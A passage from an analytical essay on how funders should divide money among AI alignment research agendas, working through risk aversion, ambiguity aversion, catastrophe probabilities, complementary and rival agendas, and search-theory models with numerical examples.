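Risk aversion also gives a funder little reason to spread its grants when they are small compared with everything else that is uncertain. In the earlier example, two agendas might each produce 100 units. If progress from all other sources is also uncertain, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 units, splitting still scores higher than concentrating, but its advantage falls from 6.25 units to about 0.35. The funder should then give B nothing if a success in B would produce even 3% less than one in A. Without the other uncertainty, a success in B could produce nearly a third less and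 B would still receive more than half of the money. Buchak cites a stronger result by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, that if the background uncertainty is wide enough and extreme results are likely enough, the option with the higher expected value is better for any risk-averse person.

A risk-averse donor who knows that everyone else is giving to A should give everything to B, to hedge the bet that the donors are making together.

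Buchak replies that two kinds of giver still have reason to diversify. Someone who focuses on a single issue or place faces less background uncertainty, and many people giving together can give enough to outweigh it. A foundation that funds much of an alignment agenda and judges its work by progress on alignment fits both descriptions. But if the foundation cares about how the whole future goes, its grants are small compared with everything else that could happen.

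This supports the advocates of a diverse alignment field better than the comparison with finance does. Buchak asks whether giving is an individual or a collective enterprise. An individual donor treats other people's gifts as fixed and will often do best by choosing one recipient. If all the donors are acting together, they should judge the whole allocation as one gamble, and a risk-averse group should usually spread its money. The AI safety advocates drew the same distinction between a researcher who specialises and a field that doesn't.

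### Risk to the world and risk to one's own record

Greaves and colleagues distinguish aversion to risk about the world from difference-making risk aversion. Even with the same risk function, a funder can have reason to make opposite choices depending on which attitude it holds.

Buchak compares three programmes that each add one unit of expected value to a world that may contain a very bad event, worth −100, or a very good one, worth 100. The insurance programme lowers the chance of the bad event by one percentage point. The lottery-ticket programme raises the chance of the good event by one percentage point. The steady programme slightly improves the ordinary state, worth 0, in which neither event happens. Suppose the good and bad events each have a 10% chance, and r(p) = p².

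| Programme | Added expected value | Added score if risk concerns the world | Score if risk concerns the difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 1 | 1.81 | 0.01 |
| Steady | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Lottery ticket | 1 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Alignment research that aims to prevent a catastrophe removes some of the worst outcomes, so a funder averse to risk about the world has an extra reason to support it. A funder averse to risk about the difference it makes will prefer the steady programme by a wide margin. Suppose it could split its money between two independent alignment agendas, each with a 1% chance of success. Success would prevent the disaster if the agenda had the whole budget, and have half that effect if it had half the money. If half the effect counts as 50 units, splitting would raise the score only from 0.01 to about 0.02. Risk aversion therefore gives this funder a much stronger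 reason to leave the field than to split its money within it. The funder might stay if it also valued smaller results, such as useful software or trained researchers.

Greaves and colleagues go further and argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better. In their example, if the donor does nothing, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails.

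| | Heads | Tails | Difference made (heads / tails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | none |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 / 20 + x |

Option A leaves the world worth 20 or 10 with equal chances. Option B leaves it worth 20 + x or 10, also with equal chances, where x is positive but may be small. B *stochastically dominates* A, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given level and a better chance of exceeding 20. It would be odd for anyone who cares only about the world to choose A. But a donor averse to risk about their own contribution may prefer A, which is certain to add 10, to B, which has an even chance of adding 20 + x or nothing. With r(p) = p² applied to the difference made, A scores 10 and B scores a quarter of 20 + x, so the donor chooses A unless x is greater than 20. In alignment, B resembles a fallback agenda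 that is useful only if the mainstream approach fails.

Their other argument concerns several donors with the same attitude. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project or a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does a small harm, as bad as losing half a life. Each risky project has a 1/2 chance of saving four lives and otherwise saves none, and if both men choose the risky projects, exactly one will succeed. If each man values the difference he makes himself and weights a probability p as r(p) = p², the risky project is worth 1 to him and the safe one 1.5. Both therefore choose the safe projects and together achieve the equivalent of three lives saved, although taking both risks would have saved four for certain. Two foundations that each insist on a visible success of their own could likewise choose safer projects over a pair of rival alignment agendas, even if funding both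 agendas would do more good.

The two men would avoid this if they cared about the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues accept this solution but ask why the group should stop at two people. They suspect that including more people will lead back to caring about how the world goes.

They don't conclude that difference-making risk aversion is always wrong, because a person can have moral aims besides benevolence. They suggest that many donors want their lives to be meaningful and fear that a failed gift would make their sacrifice pointless. But they doubt that this is a stable motive for people who find meaning in being benevolent, since such people should change their choices once they see the conflict.

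Defenders of difference-making risk aversion can reply that a donor usually knows far more about a grant's effects than about the total value of the world, so aiming for a reliable contribution might be a sensible working rule, provided the donor checks for cases like the coin toss. People also object when someone else spends millions on a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing, which suggests that they are not just worrying about their own moral record. And a community could reasonably dislike spending all its effort on a threat that was never going to materialise. This last reply is the most useful for alignment, but it concerns what the whole community achieves, so it does not explain why each funder should spread its own grants.

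*Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes changes to the rule. One is to compare sorted results, regardless of which state of the world each belongs to. In the coin toss, this means comparing the worse result of each option with the worse result of doing nothing, and the better with the better. The differences are then 10 and 10 for A, and 10 and 10 + x for B, so the donor correctly chooses B. Another proposal is to stop treating inaction as the only point of comparison. Most versions of that proposal let a third option change how the donor ranks the other two, and could favour risky bets even more than risk neutrality does. These changes answer some of the objections, but they may not leave a funder with much reason to avoid risk.

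### Taking risks on behalf of other people

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, accepts for the sake of argument that people may be risk averse in choices that affect only themselves, but argues that donors should maximise expected welfare when their choices affect others. He allows that there may be reasons to give to several charities that are compatible with this rule, but thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-making institutions, not typical individual donors.

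The intuitions in *Counterfactual Giving* fit this distinction. The writer would refuse a gamble with a 70% chance of doubling a decent retirement and a 30% chance of losing it all, but would accept the same odds to fund 2,000 scholarships instead of a certain 1,000. The scholarship gamble funds 1,400 on average, so a mildly risk-averse donor might accept it too, and even r(p) = p² only just rejects it, scoring it at 980 against the certain 1,000. The writer's response to the puzzle about 9% and 10% chances is better evidence. With scholarships in place of retirement money, the writer chose the larger gamble both times, as a risk-neutral donor could. These are one person's reactions, however, and the manuscript notes that philosophers disagree about whether such attitudes can be rational or moral.

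A medical example shows why risk neutrality might be right for gifts. Suppose 100 people have the same illness. One grant will certainly cure 50 of them, chosen at random, and another has an equal chance of curing everybody or nobody. Each patient has a 50% chance of a cure under either grant, so even a cautious patient has no selfish reason to prefer the first. A funder who chooses the first because it is less risky can't claim to be following the patients' attitudes to their own prospects.

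Buchak leaves open whether a giver should adopt their own attitude to risk, that of the people they want to help, or one that is correct for everyone. She thinks many ways of settling the question will lead to caution, since many people are cautious. She has argued elsewhere that the attitude correct for everyone is risk avoidance, while the philosopher Michael Zhao argues that it is risk neutrality.

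Using the attitudes of the people affected raises a problem that Buchak credits to Snowden. Different grants may help different people, so the funder has to decide whether to combine across people or across possible outcomes first. In the example of the 100 patients, suppose each cure counts as one unit and r(p) = p². Both grants get 25 if the funder scores each patient's prospects and then adds the scores. If the funder adds up the cures in each outcome and then applies the risk function, the certain grant gets 50 and the gamble gets 25. Risk aversion about the total therefore needs a further justification, such as a concern that the patients shouldn't all share the same bad luck.

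This problem is smaller for alignment than for medicine, because the benefits of alignment research are widely shared. If progress on alignment makes everyone equally safer, each person faces the same gamble as the population does, and the order of the steps no longer matters. A cautious population would then want the funder with two uncertain agendas to choose the split that scored 31.25 over the concentrated grant that scored 25. A funder following Snowden's rule would still be neutral, but it would be overriding the preferences of the people it wants to help.

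Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason…*, concludes that a purely altruistic donor making a single gift should choose one charity, but that over a longer period risk aversion may help donors avoid losing the motivation to give. A foundation may face the same danger if its trustees would close an alignment programme after several years without a success. Spreading grants would then protect future funding, which a risk-neutral funder also values.

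The stronger moral case for spreading alignment money depends on how the people who will live with the results feel about risk, and it holds only if progress comes in degrees. If the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, anyone who prefers no catastrophe wants to make it as likely as possible, however cautious they are.

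## Whether dislike of risk matters when the outcome is catastrophe or no catastrophe

Suppose that advanced AI leads either to catastrophe or to no catastrophe, and that a funder cares about nothing else. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe, which depends on how the funder divides its money. If u(bad) and u(good) are the funder's satisfaction with the two outcomes, its expected satisfaction is

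(1 − P) × u(bad) + P × u(good) = u(bad) + P × [u(good) − u(bad)].

The money affects only P. The term in square brackets is positive for anyone who prefers the good outcome, so the allocation with the highest P always has the highest score. Two funders could disagree greatly about how bad a catastrophe would be and still rank every allocation in the same order. The shape of the satisfaction curve matters only when some outcomes fall between the worst and the best, and this case has only those two outcomes.

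Buchak's risk function doesn't change the ranking either. Her score for two outcomes is u(bad) + r(P) × [u(good) − u(bad)], where P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and r can't fall as P rises. If r is flat over some range, a safer allocation may tie with a more dangerous one, but it never ranks below it. If catastrophe is worth 0 and avoiding it is worth 100, raising P from 90% to 92% raises the expected value from 90 to 92, the expected square-root satisfaction from 9 to 9.2, and the risk-weighted score with r(p) = p² from 81 to 84.6.

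Other rules agree because an allocation with a higher P stochastically dominates one with a lower P. Tarsney (2018) writes in *Exceeding Expectations* that he knows of no widely discussed theory of how people ought to choose that permits picking a dominated option.

The mean-minus-variance score is an exception to this pattern. With γ = 0.05, as in the $10m example, certain catastrophe scores 0, because its mean and variance are both 0. A 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900, so it scores −12.5. A funder who followed the rule would choose certain catastrophe over a 10% chance of avoiding it. Rao derived the rule for results that follow a bell curve, and a result with only two possible values is far from that shape.

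The researchers who replied in 2022 that alignment funders should ignore variance were therefore right about this case, and they didn't need to assume that funders are risk neutral. The funder might still split its budget if that raises P, as it can when returns diminish, but a risk-neutral funder would split it in the same proportions for the same reason.

### Paying people in lottery tickets

Experimental economists have used this piece of algebra for decades, often to test theories of bargaining or bidding without measuring how much each subject dislikes risk. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf (1979) had pairs of people bargain over lottery tickets instead of money. Each ticket raised its holder's chance of winning a fixed prize. Since each player would get either the prize or nothing, even a very cautious player should have valued 40 tickets exactly twice as much as 20.

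People don't reliably behave this way. Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink (1999) had one group choose between gambles that paid in money and another choose between gambles that paid in tickets. The group paid in tickets was further from risk neutrality. Glenn Harrison, Jimmy Martínez-Correa and Todd Swarthout (2013) found that a simpler version of the procedure moved their subjects significantly towards risk neutrality, so the method may work when the choice is simple enough.

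These experiments don't contradict the algebra, which describes what someone should do if they want only the prize. But they suggest that people start to treat the tickets as if they were the prize. A funder could do the same with alignment grants. In the two-outcome case, successful projects are valuable only because they make catastrophe less likely. A funder who wants at least one success for its own sake will hedge between agendas even when hedging doesn't raise P.

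### When some futures are only partly bad

Two categories, catastrophe and no catastrophe, may not be enough to describe the possible outcomes. People might lose control of some important systems but keep control of others, or avoid catastrophe and still end up with a much worse future than they could have had.

When there is a third possible outcome, maximising the chance of the best one can be a serious mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses a case from Frank Jackson, in which a doctor must treat a minor skin complaint. One drug will relieve it without curing it. Of two other drugs, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. If death is worth −100, a complete cure 100 and relief 90, the safe drug has an expected value of 90 and each of the others has an expected value of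 0. She should prescribe the safe drug, although it has no chance of producing the best outcome.

A risk-neutral doctor would make the same choice, but attitudes to risk can now matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory, which ranks options by their average satisfaction, allows for such attitudes.

Suppose a partial loss of control is worth 50, halfway between catastrophe (0) and a good future (100). Agenda A turns some partial failures into good futures, while agenda B turns some catastrophes into partial failures.

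| | Catastrophe | Partial loss of control | Good future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 20% | 30% | 50% | 65 |
| Whole budget to A | 20% | 26% | 54% | 67 |
| Whole budget to B | 17% | 33% | 50% | 66.5 |

A risk-neutral funder chooses A. A funder with the square-root satisfaction curve chooses B, which adds 0.21 to its expected satisfaction while A adds 0.12. A funder using r(p) = p² also chooses B, which adds 2.4 to the score while A adds 2.1.

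The risk-neutral funder and the square-root funder disagree only when a partial loss of control is worth between 33 and 57. Below 33 they both choose A, and above 57 they both choose B. Someone who thinks that losing control of a few systems would be either nearly harmless or nearly fatal can still use the two-outcome result.

Even when the funders disagree, neither has a reason to split. Suppose that half the budget produces half of each change in the table. An equal split then gives the square-root funder exactly the average of what A and B would give it, so the split can't beat the better of the two. The funder with r(p) = p² gets slightly less than the average from a split, which scores 46.7, while B alone scores 46.9. The same risk function favoured an equal split earlier because money there determined how much a success would achieve, whereas here it improves the odds. A cautious funder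 gains from splitting only if its grants affect how good the future will be in particular circumstances, for example if two agendas each limited the damage from a different kind of failure.

### Grants that might cause harm

Alignment research could also make things worse. It might make AI systems more capable, or lead a company to believe that a dangerous system is safe. Suppose that giving the whole budget to agenda A has a 3% chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1% chance of causing one, while giving it to agenda B has a 1.5% chance of averting a catastrophe and no chance of causing one.

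Option A lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and option B by 1.5, so anyone who cares only about whether catastrophe happens should choose A. A's 2 points are 3 points of good minus 1 point of harm, while B does no harm. A funder judging its own effect might instead count the harm it does twice as heavily as the good. A then scores 3 − 2 = 1, and B still scores 1.5. The choice switches to B once harm counts for more than one and a half times as much as good.

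This funder distinguishes three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that would have happened anyway, and a catastrophe that its own grant caused. It therefore hasn't found a mistake in the two-outcome proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an outcome can include facts about the act and who performed it, so expected utility theory can accommodate this view. Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. The drawback is that the funder chooses an allocation under which catastrophe is half a percentage point more likely, and the people who would live through it may not care who caused it. Greaves and colleagues would call this another conflict with benevolence.

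Buchak's rule is much harsher if the funder applies it to the difference its funding makes. Suppose r(p) = p², and each catastrophe averted counts as 100 units and each one caused as −100. A 1% chance of harm then gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², which is just under 2%, while a 3% chance of doing good gets a weight of 0.09%. A scores −1.9, B scores 0.02 and doing nothing scores 0. The rule therefore counts a small chance of harm about double, discounts nearly all the good, and ranks doing nothing above supporting A.

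Aversion to causing harm changes which agenda the funder picks, but it still doesn't favour a split. If half the money has half of each effect, and harm counts double, an equal split scores 1.25, midway between A's 1 and B's 1.5. A rule about avoiding harm might exclude a whole line of research, but that isn't a reason to put some money in each.

### When nobody knows the odds

By the two-outcome result, a funder should choose the allocation with the highest probability P of avoiding catastrophe. This gives less guidance to a funder who can't say what P is. Suppose there are two rival accounts of how advanced AI will behave. If the first is right, spending the whole budget on agenda A has a 10% chance of preventing catastrophe, and spending it all on agenda B has a 2% chance. If the second is right, these figures are reversed. The funder has no idea how likely each account is.

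If the funder gives everything to A, it can be sure of only a 2% chance of success, and the same is true of B. If half the money buys half the chance, an equal split gives 5% from one agenda and 1% from the other, whichever account is right. The total is about 6% (exactly 5.95%, because both agendas might succeed).

Buchak uses a rule called *α-maximin* for such choices. The funder works out the expected result under each probability it takes seriously, then gives a weight of α (alpha) to the best figure and 1 − α to the worst. A funder with α below one half is ambiguity averse. With α = 0.25, concentrating scores 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, and splitting scores 6. Making catastrophe seem worse or bending the satisfaction curve doesn't change this comparison. Ambiguity aversion is therefore still a reason to split when only catastrophe matters.

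Splitting works as a hedge only because the two chances constrain each other. If A's chance could be 2% or 10%, and B's could also be 2% or 10% whatever A's was, both could be low at once. The worst case for a split would then be 2% and the best 10%, the same as for concentrating. Buchak proves that when probabilities don't constrain each other, splitting can't beat the better of the two single grants, whatever the funder's attitude to ambiguity. Two new agendas that nobody can evaluate hedge each other only if whatever would make one likely to fail would make the other likely to succeed.

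The advice also depends heavily on the set of probabilities. Suppose we add to the original example the possibility that both agendas have only a 2% chance. The worst case for a split falls to 2%, while its best case is still 6%. With α = 0.25, the split now scores 3 and giving everything to one agenda still scores 4, so adding this one pessimistic scenario reverses the advice. Buchak's general case for splitting assumes that the two chances constrain each other symmetrically, so that if they can't both be high, they can't both be low. Alignment funders will often worry that both could be low, because every current approach might fail.

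Ambiguity aversion can also substantially reduce the expected benefit. Suppose the two accounts are equally likely and B is only half as good as A on average, with a 1% chance where A has 10% and a 5% chance where A has 2%. A funder who looks only at the worst case gives a third of the money to A and two thirds to B, which guarantees a 4% chance. Giving all the money to A would yield 6% on average, so the funder gives up a third of the expected benefit.

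Some people doubt that the funder has anything to hedge. If it has no reason to favour either account, it could treat them as equally likely. Each agenda in the original example then has a 6% chance, as does the split, so a funder with no other reason to split would be indifferent between them. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa raised a different objection to ambiguity aversion in 1961. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can toss a fair coin to decide which option to back. Before the toss, this gives the funder a 6% chance under either account without dividing the money. After the toss, though, the funder holds a grant that guarantees only a 2% chance, and it again wants to divide the money. Defenders of ambiguity aversion can reply that the funder should judge what it holds at the end, though critics can say that a sensible rule wouldn't make people regret a plan as soon as the coin lands.

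Ambiguity aversion also gives a funder a reason to leave alignment altogether. Buchak's insurance and steady programmes were each worth 1 unit on average. If nobody knows whether the insurance lowers the chance of the very bad event by 0.5 or 1.5 percentage points, a funder with α = 0.25 values it at only 0.75, while the steady programme is still worth 1. Aversion to risk about the world favours the insurance programme, so a funder averse to both risk and ambiguity could prefer either programme, depending on which aversion is stronger.

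### Uncertainty about everything else

Two lines of work show when outside uncertainty has the effect Buchak mentioned, pushing risk-averse people towards the option with the highest expected value even when outcomes come in degrees.

Tarsney starts with a gamble that has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. A cautious person could reasonably refuse it. But suppose this person cares about the total value of the world and is very unsure what that total will be without the gamble. For any given level, success raises the total to that level if it would otherwise fall short by up to two lives. Failure drops the total below that level if it would otherwise exceed it by less than one life. Success and failure are equally likely, but the first range is twice as wide as the second. If the outside uncertainty is spread almost evenly over such short distances, the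 gamble therefore makes the total more likely to reach every level. This means that it stochastically dominates doing nothing, and caution no longer justifies refusing it.

The outside uncertainty doesn't have to be enormous. Tarsney models it with a distribution that has 95% of its probability within 500 lives of the middle. He keeps the 50% chance of causing a death and varies the chance of saving two people. The gamble has a positive expected value when that chance is above 25%, and it is dominant above about 25.2%.

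Long shots are harder to justify. If success saves 2,000 people instead of two, a chance of 0.025% is enough for a positive expected value, but the gamble is dominant only above about 0.3%, 12 times higher. Tarsney also compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. However many lives are at stake, the tiny chance can't dominate if it is below roughly one divided by the width of the middle half of the outside uncertainty, measured in lives. He thinks that width is at least a billion lives, which puts the cutoff at about one in a billion or lower. A funder who thinks its grant improves the odds by much more than that can't dismiss alignment as a long shot on these grounds, but the argument gives it no reason to divide the grant.

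Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove a more general result. If one gamble has a higher average than another, there is an independent risk that, when added to both, makes the first stochastically dominate the second. For a bet that pays $12 or loses $10 with equal chances, background risk with a standard deviation of about $3,500 is enough, which is small next to the uncertainty in many people's house prices. They also prove that if two gambles have the same average but different variances, a suitable background risk makes the one with the lower variance better for every risk-averse person. A funder may therefore use variance as a tie-breaker to choose a split if two agendas are exactly as good as each other.

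The conditions are strict. The outside uncertainty must be independent of the choice and of how the chosen option turns out, and its value must simply add to the option's value. It must also have thick tails, meaning that the chance of extreme results doesn't fall too quickly. Pomatto and colleagues show that a bell curve is not enough in general, because it makes extreme results too rare, and neither is any risk with a fixed maximum and minimum. Tarsney argues that uncertainty about the total value of the universe easily meets this condition, since nobody knows how many galaxies or living beings it contains. He adds that anyone who gives even a little credence to a thick-tailed distribution ends up with thick tails, because the thickest one outweighs the others far from the centre.

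The welfare of beings in distant galaxies can affect a grant decision on Earth. Tarsney explains why with the case of Methuselah, the only being who will ever exist, who can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Methuselah may reasonably take the 100 years. Then he learns that a magic box will later add or remove a random number of years, typically thousands. The sure option no longer guarantees him 100 years, and the gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching any given total. A funder who values every life equally, wherever it is, is in the same position, because the welfare of distant beings makes the total uncertain whichever grant the funder chooses.

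For alignment, independence is the condition least likely to hold. Uncertainty about which minds are conscious, for example, would affect both how much a saved future is worth and how much value exists elsewhere, so the two would rise and fall together. The outside uncertainty must also be larger, because the stakes are larger. In the table of agendas with three outcomes, A has the higher expected value and the cautious funder prefers B. With the same kind of curve as in Tarsney's example, A becomes dominant only when the outside uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 246 units, roughly two and a half times the gap between catastrophe and a good future. Tarsney's figure of a billion lives would be far too small, since more than eight billion people are alive today. He thinks the true figure is much larger, but a funder who believes that most of the value in the universe depends on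 what happens on Earth could disagree.

This argument doesn't apply to a funder who is averse to risk about the difference it makes, because that funder doesn't count the rest of the world's value. A funder who cares about the world but faces only two outcomes doesn't need the argument. Pomatto and colleagues point out that if one option already dominates another, adding any independent risk to both leaves it dominant. So an allocation with a higher P stays ahead of one with a lower P, as long as the other uncertainty is independent of whether catastrophe happens.

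Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, reaches a similar position without appealing to distant galaxies. He argues that people should treat each decision as part of a larger series, and that all but the most risk-averse would prefer a series in which every decision maximises expected value. The argument is persuasive for a foundation that makes hundreds of unrelated grants, since good and bad luck will mostly cancel out. It is less persuasive for a series of alignment grants whose results all depend on the same few facts about advanced AI, because the foundation may be lucky or unlucky with all of them at once.

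## Whether doubt about which agenda will work is a reason to split

Funders who agree that only the chance of avoiding catastrophe matters can't know in advance which agenda will work. Whether that uncertainty is a reason to fund several agendas depends on how their results combine.

### When one success is enough

Suppose A and B are substitutes that succeed or fail independently, and that each $1m raises an agenda's chance of success by 5 percentage points. If the chances are p₁ and p₂, the chance that at least one succeeds is

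1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂.

Suppose a funder has $10m to divide between agendas A and B, needs only one to succeed, and raises an agenda's chance of success by 5 percentage points with each $1m. Giving A all the money yields a 50% chance of success. An even split gives each agenda a 25% chance, so if their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43.75%. The two agendas' chances add up to 50% however the funder divides the money, but splitting it creates a 6.25% chance that both succeed, and the second success adds nothing. So a risk-neutral funder who is unsure about both agendas should still pick one.

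Diminishing returns don't necessarily change this. Suppose that an agenda's chance of success is

p = 1 − exp(−hx),

where x is its funding in millions, exp is the exponential function and h is a rate that measures how productive the money is. With h = 0.3, the first $1m yields a 25.9% chance, the second adds 19.2 points and the third adds 14.2. But the chance that both agendas fail is

exp(−h₁x₁) × exp(−h₂x₂) = exp(−(h₁x₁ + h₂x₂)).

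The exponents add, and their sum is linear in the two grants, so all the money should go to the agenda with the higher h. If h is 0.3 for A and 0.25 for B, funding A alone gives a 95.0% chance that at least one agenda succeeds, and an even split gives 93.6%. The returns to A fall as its funding grows only because A has probably already succeeded, and in that case money given to B is wasted too.

Minimising the chance that both agendas fail is the same as maximising g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), where g(x) = −log(1 − p(x)), so g takes the place that progress had in the running example. For two equally good agendas, an even split is at least as good as any other division at every budget exactly when g is concave, meaning that its slope never rises. The slope of g is the chance, per extra dollar, that the next money succeeds given that all the earlier money has failed. In the 5-point example, this chance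 rises from 5% for the first $1m to 9% for the tenth. In the exponential example, it stays constant. A funder has a reason to split only if this chance falls as funding grows.

If A's g is 0.2√x and B's is 0.1√y, the best division is again $8m and $2m, which gives a 50.7% chance of at least one success, against 46.9% if A gets everything. When the agendas differ, concavity can make a split best but doesn't guarantee it, because B's first dollar must still raise the chance of success by more than A's last dollar would if A got everything.

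### Doubt about whether an agenda can work at all

So far, we have assumed that either agenda would succeed with enough money. But some alignment agendas may rest on a mistaken idea about how AI systems work, and no amount of money would make those succeed. Suppose each agenda has a 50% chance of being viable. A viable agenda succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−0.3x), and one that isn't viable always fails.

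| How viability is related | All $10m to A | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one agenda is viable | 47.5% | 77.7% |
| Each is viable independently | 47.5% | 62.6% |
| They are viable or not together | 47.5% | 47.5% |

In the middle row, giving A a second $5m adds only 8.7 percentage points to the overall chance, while giving it to B instead adds 23.8. The bottom row might describe two agendas that both assume future systems will resemble today's.

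The funder in this example is not risk-averse. After spending $5m on A without success, it should lower its confidence that A is viable from 50% to 18%, because a viable agenda would probably have succeeded by then. After $10m without success, its confidence should be 4.7%. The chance that the next $1m succeeds also falls, from 13.0% at the start to 4.7% after $5m and 1.2% after $10m. If the funder had been sure that A was viable, that chance would have stayed at 25.9%.

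These returns diminish even though A hasn't run out of good researchers or good projects, so a funder who asks only whether an agenda could hire more people of the same quality would miss the effect. It occurs only if a viable agenda would show success fairly soon. If A couldn't produce anything for ten years even on the best assumptions, two years without results should hardly change the funder's confidence in it.

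Splitting can make sense even when one agenda looks more promising. If h is the same for both and their viability is independent, each dollar should go to whichever agenda the funder currently has more confidence in. Suppose the budget is $10m and B has only a 20% chance of being viable. The first $4.6m goes to A, since spending that much without success would lower confidence in A to 20%. The rest is divided equally, so A ends with $7.3m and B with $2.7m, for a 50.6% chance of success. With this budget, B should get something as long as its chance of being viable is above 4.7%.

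### When every agenda has to succeed

Much of this reverses when the agendas are complements. Take the earlier pair, one agenda to detect deception and one to remove it, and assume again that each $1m adds 5 points. The chance that both succeed is p₁p₂. Giving everything to one agenda makes this chance zero, because the other can't succeed without money. An even split gives 25% × 25%, or 6.25%, which is the highest possible, so a funder with linear returns and no aversion to risk would still split.

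If both agendas must succeed, the funder should split its money evenly even if one is much more productive. Suppose each $1m adds 5 percentage points to A's chance of success but only 2.5 to B's. If A gets $x million and B gets $y million, the chance that both succeed is 0.05x × 0.025y, which for a fixed budget is still largest when x and y are equal. If the agendas were substitutes, the funder would give B nothing.

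A small donor should still choose one recipient, as in the proof about small gifts, but often not the one that looks strongest. Suppose others have given $6m to A and $2m to B, and each $1m raises the recipient's chance of success by 5 points. Another $1m would then raise the chance that both succeed by 0.5 points if it goes to A and by 1.5 points if it goes to B.

Doubt about viability also works differently for complements. With h = 0.3 and an even split of $10m, two complements succeed 30.2% of the time if they are either both viable or both not, and 15.1% of the time if their viability is independent. If exactly one is viable, they never succeed. A funder should therefore prefer complements that share assumptions, whereas opposing assumptions were better for substitutes.

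Real problems may involve both rival agendas and agendas that depend on each other. Suppose that A and B are rival ways to detect deception, each with an independent 50% chance of being viable, and that C, which is certainly viable, is a way to remove it. The best division of $10m gives about $2.7m each to A and B and $4.6m to C, for a 35.8% chance of success. Funding only A and C gives at most a 30.2% chance. A funder can't choose well between these divisions by ranking the three agendas separately, because C's value depends on whether anyone can detect the deception.

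### Searching where the target might not be

The arithmetic of viability has long been used in naval search. In 1946 Bernard Koopman wrote up the US Navy's work on dividing a fixed amount of searching between areas of sea, for instance to find an enemy submarine or a downed pilot. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives the simplest version. A stationary target is in exactly one of two regions, and the searcher has a fixed length of track to divide between them. Because navigation is imperfect, the searcher sometimes crosses water already covered. If the target is in a given region, the chance of finding it is therefore 1 − exp(−hx), where x is the length of track in that region and h is higher for smaller regions. This is the model in the top row of the table, with regions in place of agendas.

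Engler's solution sets a threshold for each region and gives the region no effort below it. Suppose a funder thinks agenda A has a 70% chance of being the viable one and agenda B has a 30% chance, with h = 0.3 for both. If the budget is under $2.8m, all of it goes to A. The funder splits any money above that equally, so a $10m budget gives A $6.4m and B $3.6m. The chance of success is then 79.5%, compared with 66.5% if A gets everything. Giving A the whole $10m would be best only if A were at least about 20 times as likely as B to be the viable agenda.

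Engler reports Koopman's surprising finding that, in the two-region search, spending half the budget and then reconsidering how to split the rest does not raise the chance of success. In the example, the first $5m would go $3.9m to A and $1.1m to B. If neither succeeds, the funder is now equally confident in the two agendas, so it splits the next $5m evenly and ends up with the same totals it would have chosen at the start. The original plan already allowed for early failure, since the later money matters only in that case. Waiting does save the later money if the early spending succeeds.

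The funder doesn't need to know its final budget either. A *uniformly optimal* plan gives the best chance of success at every moment, and here it means giving A the first $2.8m and then funding both equally. That suits a funder who doesn't know how much time is left to solve a problem.

Koopman's formula is less well supported for research than for submarine searches. Koopman first set out the theory in a confidential report, then gave it a new treatment in an open journal (1957), and de Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) extended it to detection curves of other shapes. The exponential curve fits many military searches, but Engler notes that it fails for mineral and oil prospecting, which research probably resembles more closely. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) adds that the optimal plan maximises the searcher's own estimate of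 success, while the real chance depends only on where the target is and how much effort went there. The funder's 79.6% is an average of 85.4% if A is the viable agenda and 65.9% if B is, weighted by its 70% estimate that A is viable. The plan is optimal only relative to that estimate, which may be poor.

### Learning before committing more

An agenda's lack of success so far is only weak evidence about whether it is viable. A funder can do better if cheap early work shows which agenda is viable before the expensive work begins. In the middle row of the table, each agenda's viability is independent of the other's, and an even split gives a 62.6% chance of success. Suppose a $1m pilot study would reveal for certain whether A is viable, without bringing it any closer to success. If the funder runs the pilot, then gives the remaining $9m to A if it is viable and to B if it isn't, the chance of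 success rises to 70.0%. The pilot would be worth funding even if it cost nearly $4m of the $10m.

If a perfect pilot is available, doubt about which agenda will work is a reason to run the pilot first and then give the whole remaining budget to one agenda. If A and B are either both viable or both not viable, the pilot is useless, because a failure in A rules out B as well.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, made a similar case for the US Air Force while at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised it. He thought parallel projects made most sense when the technical advance was large, nobody knew which design was best and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system. A 1961 article by Nelson gave a numerical example, which Scherer (2011) sets out in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Each prototype of a new fighter aircraft costs $10m and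 takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good (a 40% chance) and needs another $50m and 20 months, or poor and needs another $100m and 50 months. The Air Force develops a good design if it has one.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months |

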